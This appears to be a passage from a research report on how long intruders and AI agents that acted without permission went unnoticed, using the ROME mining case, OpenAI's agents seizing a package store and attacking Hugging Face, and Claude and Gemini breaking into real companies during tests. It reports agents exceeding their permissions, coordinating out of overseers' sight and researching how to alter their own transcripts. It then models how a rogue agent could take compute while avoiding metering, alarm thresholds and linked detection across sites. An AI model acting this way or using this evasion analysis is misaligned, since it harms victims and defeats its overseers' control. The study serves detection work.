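The operation was publicly known by then, but the malware on individual servers went unnoticed. ESET had published a long paper on the operation in 2014, and it kept growing even after one of the people behind it was arrested and convicted. In 2021, Dutch police found Ebury on the server of someone whose cryptocurrency had been stolen, and contacted ESET. Working with the police gave ESET much better information about the group's recent activities. ESET's timeline of infections comes from a database the criminals kept of the servers they had compromised.

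Even that database can't show how long a typical server stayed infected. Vumetric's *Ebury botnet malware infected 400,000 Linux servers since 2009* (2024) quotes ESET as saying that the data don't indicate when the attackers lost access to each system.

The totals do allow a rough estimate. If new infections arrive at a steady rate and the number of infected servers stays level, then

average length of infection = number infected at one time / new infections per year.

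About 400,000 servers infected in almost 15 years is roughly 27,000 a year. With 100,000 infected at one time, the average infection would last about 3.7 years. However, ESET found that some incidents added tens of thousands of servers at once. If one happened shortly before the count in late 2023, the true average could be a matter of months. As with Vollgar, the length of an infection is only a rough guide to dwell time.

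Many of the victims are hosting providers, which rent out servers. ESET rented a virtual server from one of them as an experiment, and Ebury had infected it within seven days. If a customer found the malware and moved to a new server at the same provider, that server might well have been infected too.

| Case | Start | End | Length | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM intrusions | Varies | Detection, by September 2025 | 393 days on average | Scans of backups in some cases |
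| Volexity's investigation | March 2024 or earlier | Detection in September 2025 | At least 18 months | Unusual traffic from an appliance |
| UNMC | First access on 20 September 2023 | End of access on 3 February 2026 | 867 days | News of a flaw in REDCap |
| Other medical research institutions | September 2023 (whole campaign) | At least November 2025 (whole campaign) | Over a year at individual victims | Google's research |
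| Ebury | 2009 (whole operation) | Still active in late 2023 | Unknown for individual servers | For one server, a police inquiry into stolen cryptocurrency |

In the last three rows, the victims' own monitoring seems to have played little part in exposing the intruder. How long the intruder stayed depended on when a software flaw became known, when Google's researchers came across the campaign, or when the police had a reason to examine a server.

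### Why these intruders last so long

BRICKSTORM is the clearest example of what happens when equipment isn't monitored. Even excellent endpoint detection on every company laptop can miss an intruder working from a firewall. But a lack of monitoring tools doesn't explain every long intrusion, because Ebury lasted on ordinary Linux servers, many of which could have run security software. Ebury hides its files and processes from the administrator. The Hacker News' *Hackers Hid Vasilek Backdoor in VMware Tools During 2-Year Russian Healthcare Intrusion* (2026) describes a similar approach by a group called the Cyber Partisans, who kept access to a Russian healthcare network for nearly two years with malware hidden among VMware's utilities.

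Valid credentials also help intruders go unnoticed. In Volexity's case, the intruders signed in to the victim's Microsoft 365 service with stolen credentials and routed the connection through the infected storage system. The login appeared to come from the victim's own network, so rules that block logins from unusual places were less likely to stop it. Mandiant says that intruders who stay for more than a year often rely on legitimate credentials more than on custom malware, which puts them in much the same position as a dishonest employee. Stolen credentials can also still work after a clean-up, since deleting the malware doesn't change the passwords.

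Spies also do very little that anyone could notice. In a log published by Yoder and colleagues, an intruder copied a virtual machine and deleted the copy 28 minutes later. Relaying a few connections and reading selected mailboxes don't slow a server down or add much to a bill. Ebury's operators were more active, but ESET's *Ebury botnet alive & growing* lists spam, redirected web traffic and stolen credentials among their sources of income. None of these requires much processor time on each machine.

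Mandiant also found no case where BRICKSTORM's operators used the same malware sample or control address (the internet address from which they directed the malware) against more than one victim. CISA found the miner at a federal agency because its traffic went to an address already linked to such attacks. That method couldn't identify a BRICKSTORM victim, even one that kept perfect records of its own traffic.

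Erased or expired logs affect detection more indirectly, by making it harder to check a warning about something that happened long ago. They don't hide what an intruder is doing today. Suppose a company keeps 90 days of logs, and a researcher publishes the traces left by a break-in technique. If an intruder used it against the company 393 days ago, those traces have been gone for about ten months. The company can then find the intruder only through more recent activity, which a careful spy keeps to a minimum.

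Mandiant also found scripts that intruders had used to obscure how they got in. Intruders may not need to erase anything on network devices, because many have so little storage that a restart can destroy the evidence. After the incident at UNMC, it moved to a version of REDCap with enhanced logging, which suggests that the old version recorded less than the investigators needed.

### What heavy computing would change

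None of these intruders is known to have needed much processing power, so their long stays show how long access can last, not how long someone could run heavy work. A simple model shows how different the two can be. Let a be the chance per day that the victim notices the access itself, and u the chance per day that the victim notices the computing. If both are small, constant and independent, the intruder lasts on average about

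1/(a + u) days.

BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for a mean of 393 days while doing almost no computing, which puts a, the daily chance that the access itself is noticed, at about 0.0025. If computing added a daily chance u of 0.1, an intruder would last about 10 days on average instead of 393. Hiding the access better would hardly help, because the average would still be 10 days even if a were zero. With a job light enough to add only 0.0005, the intruder would last about 330 days. These values of u are made up, and the real value for a given load still has to be established.

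Unauthorized computing can even expose other intruders who would otherwise have stayed hidden. In Kutscher's example, coin miners exposed two state-backed groups this way.

Unmonitored equipment would be less useful to someone who needs a lot of computing power, such as to run an AI model, than to a spy, because most appliances have little. Even a backdoor has to use computing power sparingly on such devices. In September 2025, Mandiant saw intruders replacing BRICKSTORM with newer malware called GRIMBOLT. Google says GRIMBOLT's design improves performance on "resource-constrained appliances".

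Virtualization systems are the important exception. The physical servers can be powerful, and Mandiant warns that an intruder who controls the hypervisor can create unmanaged virtual machines without triggering endpoint detection. An intruder could hide heavy computation from security software this way, but it would be harder to hide the extra electricity use or the loss of processor time on the owner's other virtual machines. The hypervisor also normally logs the creation of a virtual machine, though this helps only if someone collects and reads the logs. Many of these servers have no GPUs, which limits their value for AI work.

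Valid credentials would help a heavy user log in unnoticed just as much as they help a spy. They don't reduce the load or the bill, although someone with a legitimate account may be able to explain both, as the researcher who mined cryptocurrency on NSF-funded supercomputers tried to do.

Intruders who use a lot of computing power can't hide through low activity unless they spread the work over many victims. If Ebury's operators had taken 1% of the processor time on each of 100,000 servers, they would have had the equivalent of 1,000 full servers, and few owners would have noticed. This could work for cryptocurrency mining, where each machine can work on its own piece of the calculation, but it is much less suitable for running a large AI model, whose processors have to exchange data quickly. Spreading out also gives more people a chance to find the malware, and finding it on one machine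 can expose the others if they have a file or an address in common.

Missing logs would probably be least helpful to unauthorized users who consume the most compute, because heavy use produces new evidence every day and the owner can notice it without last year's records. The owner would still need those records to work out when the misuse began and how much compute was taken.

A patient intruder could also combine long access with short periods of heavy use. Someone who had been inside a network for a year might run heavy work only over a holiday weekend, so the dwell time would be more than a year but only three days of compute would be stolen. If the owner then removed the programs but missed a stolen password, the intruder could return and repeat this, as the intruders in Volexity's case returned after the first clean-up. Ten such weekends would add up to a month of heavy computing, even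 if the owner stopped each one within three days. An intruder probably couldn't repeat this ten times, though, because the owner is likely to watch more closely after the first one or two.

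## AI agents that acted without permission and how they were noticed

An AI agent that a company is training or testing is in much the same position as a human insider, except that the company usually keeps a transcript, a step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and did. Most agents known to have acted without permission were in training or testing at the time, and some still went unnoticed for months.

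### Mining during the training of ROME

ROME is an AI model that writes and runs programs. Its developers trained it partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model works on each task in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate its actions from other systems. According to ROME's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), an agent used the developers' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during this training. Mining was not part of any task or needed to complete one.

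Early one morning, a firewall run by Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. The violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the strange traffic coincided with attempts in which the agent was running code. The agent's logs showed it starting the programs responsible.

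The wrong first guess could have let the agent continue. Someone who suspects an outside attacker will probably change passwords and look for the point of entry, and neither would stop an agent that the team itself restarts with every training run.

*Let It Flow* doesn't report when the mining happened, how long it lasted or how much processor time it used. The mining may have come in short bursts. This stage of training can last hundreds of seconds at a time, and the training software reclaims computing resources from sandboxes as it goes. A miner that couldn't outlive its sandbox would therefore run for only a few minutes, which would fit the irregular alerts. Even so, 1,000 attempts that each mined for five minutes on one GPU would use about 83 GPU-hours.

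The account is open to some doubt. The passage on the mining is short and includes no wallet address, amount mined or log extract that an outsider could check. Traffic that looks like mining doesn't prove that anyone mined. The match in timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agents in training run code so much of the time that traffic from almost any source would often coincide with it. The logs of the agent starting the programs are better evidence, but an agent could start a miner by installing someone else's software without recognising what was in it. That would still be unauthorized compute use, but it would be weaker evidence that training can lead an agent to seek out processors.

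### OpenAI's agents between April and July 2026

ROME's developers gave no dates, but OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The agents worked in sandboxes with access to an internal store called Artifactory, which OpenAI intended them to use only for fetching software packages.

On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and left their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the open internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

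On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before.

The agents used the store so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found a user account and software that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and recognised the signs of a takeover. They took the store offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. CSIRO's contractor had been noticed in a similar way, after his mining impaired the agency's supercomputers.

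OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July with a rebuilt store. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July (times are in UTC) and had a new message board by that afternoon. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started. About 700 of the board's users took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

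Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI-driven intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual requests connected with the package store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems.

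The alert had come from a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its break-in. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for about a week.

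Containment took longer than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models that drove the attack, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

The first round of activity went unnoticed for 40 to 76 days, depending on the starting point. Responders recognised the takeover on 5 July, 76 days after an agent left an unexplained file in the store on 20 April, 54 days after the first message, and 40 days after the first successful internet access.

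### How quickly Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the agents much faster than OpenAI did. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and were running their own commands there by that afternoon. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the agents probably went unnoticed for between two and five days. OpenAI took nine days from the same starting point to learn that its agents were involved, even with the help of a public announcement.

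Hugging Face detected the compromise when its monitoring system, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts, linked several of them. Investigators then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company has since arranged for severe alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some weekend alerts may have waited.

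Hugging Face also had an easier task than OpenAI. Nobody at Hugging Face had approved the programs running on its systems, so it only had to notice them. OpenAI's responders were looking at a test in which agents were supposed to attack certain targets, so they had to decide whether the agents were attacking the right ones.

### Anthropic's search of stored transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days.

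In each incident, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's systems in an exercise built by Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers. A misconfiguration left the exercise connected to the internet, and Claude broke into real organisations. In the most serious incident, it got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

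Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would probably have missed all three incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so the chance of reading even one of those six was about 4% (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000).

The July review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to search the records to save time, and the agent left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The incident had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

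Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in a second scan. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out milder incidents or any that the first scan failed to flag.

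The runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was short compared with the time it took to discover the misuse. In the January incident, more than 99% of the delay in discovery came after the agent had finished. No alarm could have contained the incident by then, but earlier discovery would have let the victims change their passwords sooner and might have prevented the later incidents.

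During one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 outside systems had installed and run it. PyPI had detected only that the package was malicious, and Anthropic didn't learn that its model was responsible until the July review.

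Searches like Anthropic's depend on accurate transcripts. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, but in the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false steps, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR and OpenAI may both be right, because a log can accurately record what an agent typed and still be misleading about what happened next.

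### Google, Meta and a German wiki

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, also during tests that Irregular ran. The model stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular says it notified all the relevant AI developers in late July, which suggests a delay of about two to three months. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September.

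Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company during cybersecurity testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The announcement doesn't include the date of the break-in, so it can't be used to work out how long the break-in went unnoticed.

Anthropic's search probably prompted Irregular's notices, since Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led indirectly to the discovery of Google's incidents as well as Anthropic's. The delays would then depend mostly on how long before late July each incident happened. An agent's break-in at a company in June would have gone unnoticed for a month, and the same break-in in January for six or seven months. Without the disclosure, all of these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

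OpenAI's agents also left more than 15,000 publicly visible edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June 2026. Researchers didn't discover them until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was three to four months after the edits began. The agents seem to have used the wiki to coordinate with each other, much as they had used the package store. A visitor might easily have mistaken the edits for spam.

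OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and another four a month later. The company rated two of those four as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

| Case | Start | First known alert or sighting | Detection | End of the activity | How it came to light |
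|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Unknown | Firewall alerts, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alert times matched with training records |
| OpenAI, first message board | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May | 5 July | 5 July, but agents resumed by 8 July | An outage |
| OpenAI, second message board | 8 July 2026 | 19 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Shutdown began on 19 July | A security alert |
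| Hugging Face, as the victim | 11 July 2026 | Unknown | 13 to 16 July | 13 July | AI-assisted sorting of alerts |
| DseWiki | May 2026 | Late August | Late August | June | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | August | After 10 to 34 hours | Records gathered for METR |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 23 July | 24 July | After 10 to 34 hours per run | Search of 141,006 transcripts |
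| Google | May 2026 | Unknown | By late July | The model stopped | Probably a notice from Irregular |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

### Taking compute and breaking in

Only the ROME case is mainly about compute. The mining took GPUs away from training and, according to the developers, raised their costs. In most of the other cases, agents broke into systems to look for information that would help them with a test, which required little of the victim's processing power.

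OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents had also set up a small application on Hugging Face's hosting service under someone else's account. Both were technically unauthorized compute use, but they would hardly have shown up in the system load or on a bill.

The agents may have diverted much more of OpenAI's own compute. OpenAI had assigned processors to about 1,200 agents for a test, but they spent part of the time running a message board, trying to cheat and attacking another company. Similarly, the researcher who mined bitcoins used supercomputer time granted for his research. The total load would probably have looked normal, because the agents would have used processors for the test anyway. Even strict compute accounting could have missed the diversion, since every hour belonged to an approved job.

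None of these cases therefore shows how long an agent could take large amounts of extra compute before anyone noticed. The ROME case comes closest, but its duration is unknown. The alerts in that case also included mining traffic, which other unauthorized uses of compute might not produce.

### From a record to an alert, and from an alert to recognition

AI companies' transcripts record an agent's misuse almost as soon as it begins, so if the transcript counts as the first signal, nearly all of the delay in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases came after it. It is more informative to divide the delay into the time before and after an alarm went off or a person first saw something wrong.

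| Case | From the start to the first alert or sighting | From there to detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first message board | 14 days | 40 days |
| OpenAI, second message board | Almost 11 days | Under 6 hours |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | 84 to 113 days | 1 day |
| ROME | Unknown | Unknown, but over several training runs |

For most of the delay at Anthropic, nobody was looking at the records. Once staff looked, they needed only a day. With OpenAI's first message board, people saw evidence early but didn't understand it, which accounted for about three quarters of the 54-day delay. More alarms would have helped at Anthropic but perhaps not at OpenAI, because OpenAI already had an alert on 27 June.

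OpenAI's responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym that day and made the reasonable mistake of treating this as a sufficient explanation, since ExploitGym agents are supposed to probe systems for weaknesses. But knowing the source didn't show whether the agents had permission to scan that network. METR's staff had made a similar mistake about the heavy use of its stolen key.

The evidence was also spread among different people. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it again on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it when they rebuilt the package store in early July. They fixed the flaw that had given agents control of the store, but agents were communicating through the rebuilt store within three days.

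It is hard to judge how much an earlier stop would have achieved. The attack on Hugging Face and all 70,000 messages that METR counted came after the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, and six days later they were inside Hugging Face. Stopping the test in June would probably have prevented the attack only if someone had also understood what the agents were using the store for.

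## How much compute an AI agent could use before detection

The known incidents don't establish how much compute an agent could take before someone noticed, but a simple model shows what that amount depends on.

### Two sources of detection

Suppose an agent runs on c processors without permission. As in the earlier model of a long-staying spy, a is the daily chance that someone notices the access itself. Each processor adds a further chance k per day that someone notices the consumption itself, through a bill, a power reading or a shortage of free machines. The detection rate is then a + kc. If it stays constant, the average dwell time is

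1/(a + kc) days.

The agent uses c processors throughout, so its expected compute is

c/(a + kc) processor-days,

where a processor-day is one processor running for one day.

The values below are only illustrative. The value of a is 1/122 per day, based on the median of 122 days that Mandiant reports for espionage, which the model treats as a mean. The value of k, 1/1,220 per processor per day, is invented and means that ten processors double the detection rate.

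| Processors | Expected dwell time | Expected compute (processor-days) | Expected compute if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 days | 111 | 122 |
| 10 | 61 days | 610 | 1,220 |
| 100 | 11 days | 1,109 | 12,200 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 1,208 | 122,000 |

An agent that goes from 100 processors to 1,000 gains only 9% more compute, because it loses them about nine times as fast. Its expected compute can't exceed 1/k, which is 1,220 processor-days here, however many processors it takes. Each processor-day has about a 1 in 1,220 chance of exposing the agent, whether 1,000 processors run for one day or one processor runs for 1,000 days.

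The limit applies to the average amount of compute used before detection, so an individual agent can exceed it by chance. If the detection rate is constant, about one agent in twenty will use more than three times the average.

### What metering changes

If nobody measures consumption, k is zero and an agent on 1,000 processors uses an expected 122,000 processor-days before detection, about a hundred times as much as with metering. Better metering limits a large theft far more than better login checks do. At 1,000 processors, doubling k lowers the expected compute from 1,208 processor-days to 607, while doubling a lowers it only to 1,196. Better login checks help more against an agent on a single processor, where doubling a lowers the expected compute from 111 processor-days to 58 and doubling k lowers it only to 102.

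The model covers only compute used before detection, but the processors keep running until containment. A response that takes d days adds c × d processor-days, with no upper limit. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In that time, 10,000 processors would use about 2,300 processor-days, nearly twice the model's maximum for average use before detection. Against a very large theft, a faster shutdown would therefore save more compute than a better meter.

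Known thefts give a rough idea of a realistic k, because the average amount stolen estimates 1/k when consumption exposes the thief. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, charges $64 an hour for 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or $48 per processor-day. At that price, 1,220 processor-days cost about $58,600. The charges at Digital River come to about 940 processor-days, those at the startup in Mexico to 1,700, USAID's to 10,400 and METR's to 12,500. The invented value of k is within the range of these cases but towards the strict end. However, large thefts are more likely to become public, and two of the four were thefts of model access, whose price covers more than the processors.

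### Thresholds, changing rates and separate sites

Many real alarms have a fixed threshold instead of a detection rate that rises smoothly. Suppose an alarm goes off immediately when more than 100 unexplained processors are running, and the chance of detection doesn't otherwise depend on how many the agent uses. An agent with 100 processors would keep them for 122 days on average and get 12,200 processor-days, while one with 101 would lose them the same day. The owner would have to lower the threshold to ten processors to limit the agent to 1,220 processor-days. This assumes that the agent knows the threshold, since an agent that guesses too high would be detected.

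Other alarms compare usage with its normal variation. By the earlier formula for spending, a theft of c processors stands out after about (3σ/c)² days, where σ is the typical daily swing in the number of processors used. This adds roughly c²/(9σ²) to the detection rate, so doubling the theft quadruples that addition. Beyond a certain point, an agent that takes more per day gets less in total before it is detected. With a = 1/122 and swings of 100 processors, the agent gets the most by taking about 27 processors, which yield about 1,660 processor-days. Taking 1,000 processors yields only about 90 processor-days if the check runs continuously.

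The most compute an agent can expect to get under this kind of alarm is proportional to σ. If the owner's usage swings by 1,000 processors instead of 100, the agent does best by using about 270 processors, which yields about 16,600 processor-days. An AI company whose training runs and evaluations start and stop unpredictably could easily have swings that large.

The detection rate can also change while the agent is running. Suppose an agent on 100 processors takes ten days to work out how the owner measures usage, then hides nine tenths of its consumption. It has about a 41% chance of lasting the ten days, and hiding raises its expected compute from 1,109 processor-days to about 3,100. A monthly bill raises the detection rate late in the theft. If an accountant is certain to recognise the charges after 34 days, an agent on ten processors gets an average of about 260 processor-days rather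 than 610. The bill hardly affects an agent on 1,000 processors, because someone will almost always notice the agent before the bill arrives.

Owners also differ in whether they meter consumption. Suppose nine in ten meter it as in the model and the rest don't. An agent that picks an owner at random and runs 1,000 processors would use about 13,300 processor-days on average, and more than 90% of that average comes from owners who don't meter.

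The limit of 1/k applies to each site separately, so an agent can get around it by using several sites. The next table shows 1,000 processors divided among sites with different owners. Each site has the same a and k as before.

| Sites | Processors at each | Expected compute if detection ends only one site | Expected compute if detection at one site ends all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,208 | 1,208 |
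| 10 | 100 | 11,091 | 1,109 |
| 100 | 10 | 61,000 | 610 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 110,909 | 111 |

An AI agent that spreads copies of itself across machines with different owners can use much more compute before detection if the owners never share what they find, but it ends up worse off if one discovery leads to the rest. Copies that share a password or report to the same address are easy to link. Several victims may also use the same cloud provider, which can recognise a pattern across accounts, as AWS did in November 2025.

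### From processor-days to running copies

An AI model has to fit in the memory of the processors that run it, which sets a minimum size for each site. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make it up). Hyperstack measured its files at about 1,561 gigabytes. One copy barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors and needs at least 16 of the older B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running such models. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* gives set-ups for 16 GB200 or 32 H200 processors, and Hyperstack used 32 H100s. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size and shares the top of the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

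Smaller models need much less. The FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which stores its numbers in a compact format, runs on eight H200s, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.2*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B runs on two H100s and Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, which costs $1 to $2 an hour.

| Model and hardware for one copy | Copies on 1,000 processors | Copy-days with metering (1.2 days) | Copy-days without metering (122 days) |
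|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 8 B300s | 125 | 151 | 15,250 |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s | 31 | 37 | 3,782 |
| GLM-5.2, 8 H200s | 125 | 151 | 15,250 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 2 H100s | 500 | 604 | 61,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1 A100 | 1,000 | 1,208 | 122,000 |

A copy-day is one copy running for one day. The table uses the same k for every processor, but a B300 costs more and draws more power than an A100, so its owner would probably notice unauthorized use sooner.

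One copy of a model can run many agents at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists a set-up on 16 GB200 processors for up to 56 simultaneous sessions. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's second message board. At 56 agents per copy, that many would need 22 copies on 352 processors. In the model with metering, they would run for about 3.4 days before detection.

The memory requirement also limits how many sites an agent can use. If each site needs eight processors for a copy of Kimi K3, the agent can divide 1,000 processors among at most 125 sites. If each detection shut down only one site, these sites would yield about 67,800 processor-days, compared with 110,909 for single-processor sites. A small model can run on more sites but is less capable.

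### An agent inside its developer

The closest human parallels to an agent inside the company that developed it are the researcher who mined bitcoins on NSF-funded supercomputers and the CSIRO contractor.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

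METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, reports that a rogue agent might have been able to get enough unmonitored compute for about one copy of an existing frontier model. Anthropic's monitoring wasn't very likely to catch a rogue model in any specific case. But an agent needs to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and Rein estimated that the company would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most.

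In the illustrative model, one copy on eight processors lasts 68 days, much longer than Rein's estimate. The value of a is probably too low for an agent doing something forbidden, because its actions can expose it even when its compute use doesn't. If a is 1/7 per day instead, the copy lasts 6.7 days and uses 54 processor-days. The change barely affects a large deployment, and one with 1,000 processors would still use about 1,040 processor-days.

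An agent may start with access to far more processors than it needs to run one copy of itself. 80,000 Hours says agents were able to take roughly as much compute as the employee they worked for could access, which might be a lot at an AI company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents could write malware that infiltrates a developer's infrastructure and leads to uncontrolled scaling of harmful capabilities on the developer's servers. Other jobs might then slow down, which could expose the theft, as impaired systems did at CSIRO.

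The model fits less well when an agent diverts processors that the company has already assigned to it, as OpenAI's agents did, because k is then close to zero however good the meter is. The size and length of the approved job limit how much compute the agent can divert, and someone has to check what the agent is running to detect the diversion.

### An agent in a victim's cloud account

The model applies best to a hijacked cloud account, because each processor the agent adds increases the victim's bill. The closest human cases are the AWS campaign and the mining at USAID. The theft from METR would be a better guide for an agent that stole a model key instead.

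A miner can profit from machines that last only a day, since the mining pool pays for whatever they computed before they were shut down. An agent might also get something useful done in a day, especially if it saves its work elsewhere before the victim deletes the machines. It also wouldn't need much time to start. Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the containers started, about as long as the ten minutes the AWS intruders needed to start mining.

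An AI agent would leave different evidence from a miner. It would not connect to a mining pool, but it would have to bring in more than 1,500 gigabytes of model files and rent large groups of expensive GPU machines. Many customers have never rented such machines, and their quotas may not allow it. An agent could avoid some of this by using a small model on one or two processors, or by choosing a victim that runs large models every day.

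An AI agent also needs a model to run. A frontier model would have to steal or recreate its own weights, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out, and might need substantially more hardware than the small models in that study. At Anthropic and OpenAI, access to the weights requires approval from two people, according to 80,000 Hours. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because its weights are public.

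### An agent that pays its own way

An agent could also earn money and rent processors like any other customer. METR described this possibility in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication, where AI agents fund themselves, acquire processors and run more copies outside anyone's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR's analysis, adds that such agents would need to install and maintain the copies and adapt to security measures.

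No victim sees a bill for the compute in this setting. A cloud provider normally has little reason to question a customer who pays on time. The providers in the Nebraska case asked about unpaid balances, which an agent that paid its bills wouldn't have. In the model, k could be close to zero even at a provider that measures every processor to the second, because the meter shows only what the customer has bought. If the agent got its money through fraud, the victims would notice the missing money, but nothing on their own systems would lead them to the processors.

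This may not strictly be unauthorized compute use, because the provider has agreed to rent out the machines, though it may have agreed because of a false identity. But nobody responsible for the agent has given permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agents that keeps running without such permission after its task has ended. The agents' actions could still be traced to the organization that first deployed them, but nobody would be overseeing the agents and no single party could shut them all down.

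The most practical objection is that the agent has to earn enough to rent the processors. At Hyperstack's price, running one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s costs $1,536 a day, or about $561,000 a year. A thousand H100s would cost $48,000 a day. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. According to 80,000 Hours, it made nothing in any of four runs. The $5,000 would have paid to run one copy of Kimi K3 for a little over three days. This is good evidence that agents in the first half of 2026 couldn't yet earn enough to run a large model, but weaker evidence about a small model on a single A100, which costs only $24 to $48 a day.

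Identity checks are another obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports research in which models could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs, but couldn't complete the whole replication process and had particular trouble with identity verification. That research tested models older than today's. A person could also pass the checks for an agent, knowingly or not, so the obstacle may depend as much on how carefully providers check as on what the model can do.

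Governments could also make it harder to buy compute. A large cluster needs a seller, a building and a lot of electricity, so the more processors an agent rents, the more people could question it. But such controls would mainly limit the size of each site. Agents that rented a few machines from each of many providers would be difficult to find, particularly if some countries didn't cooperate.

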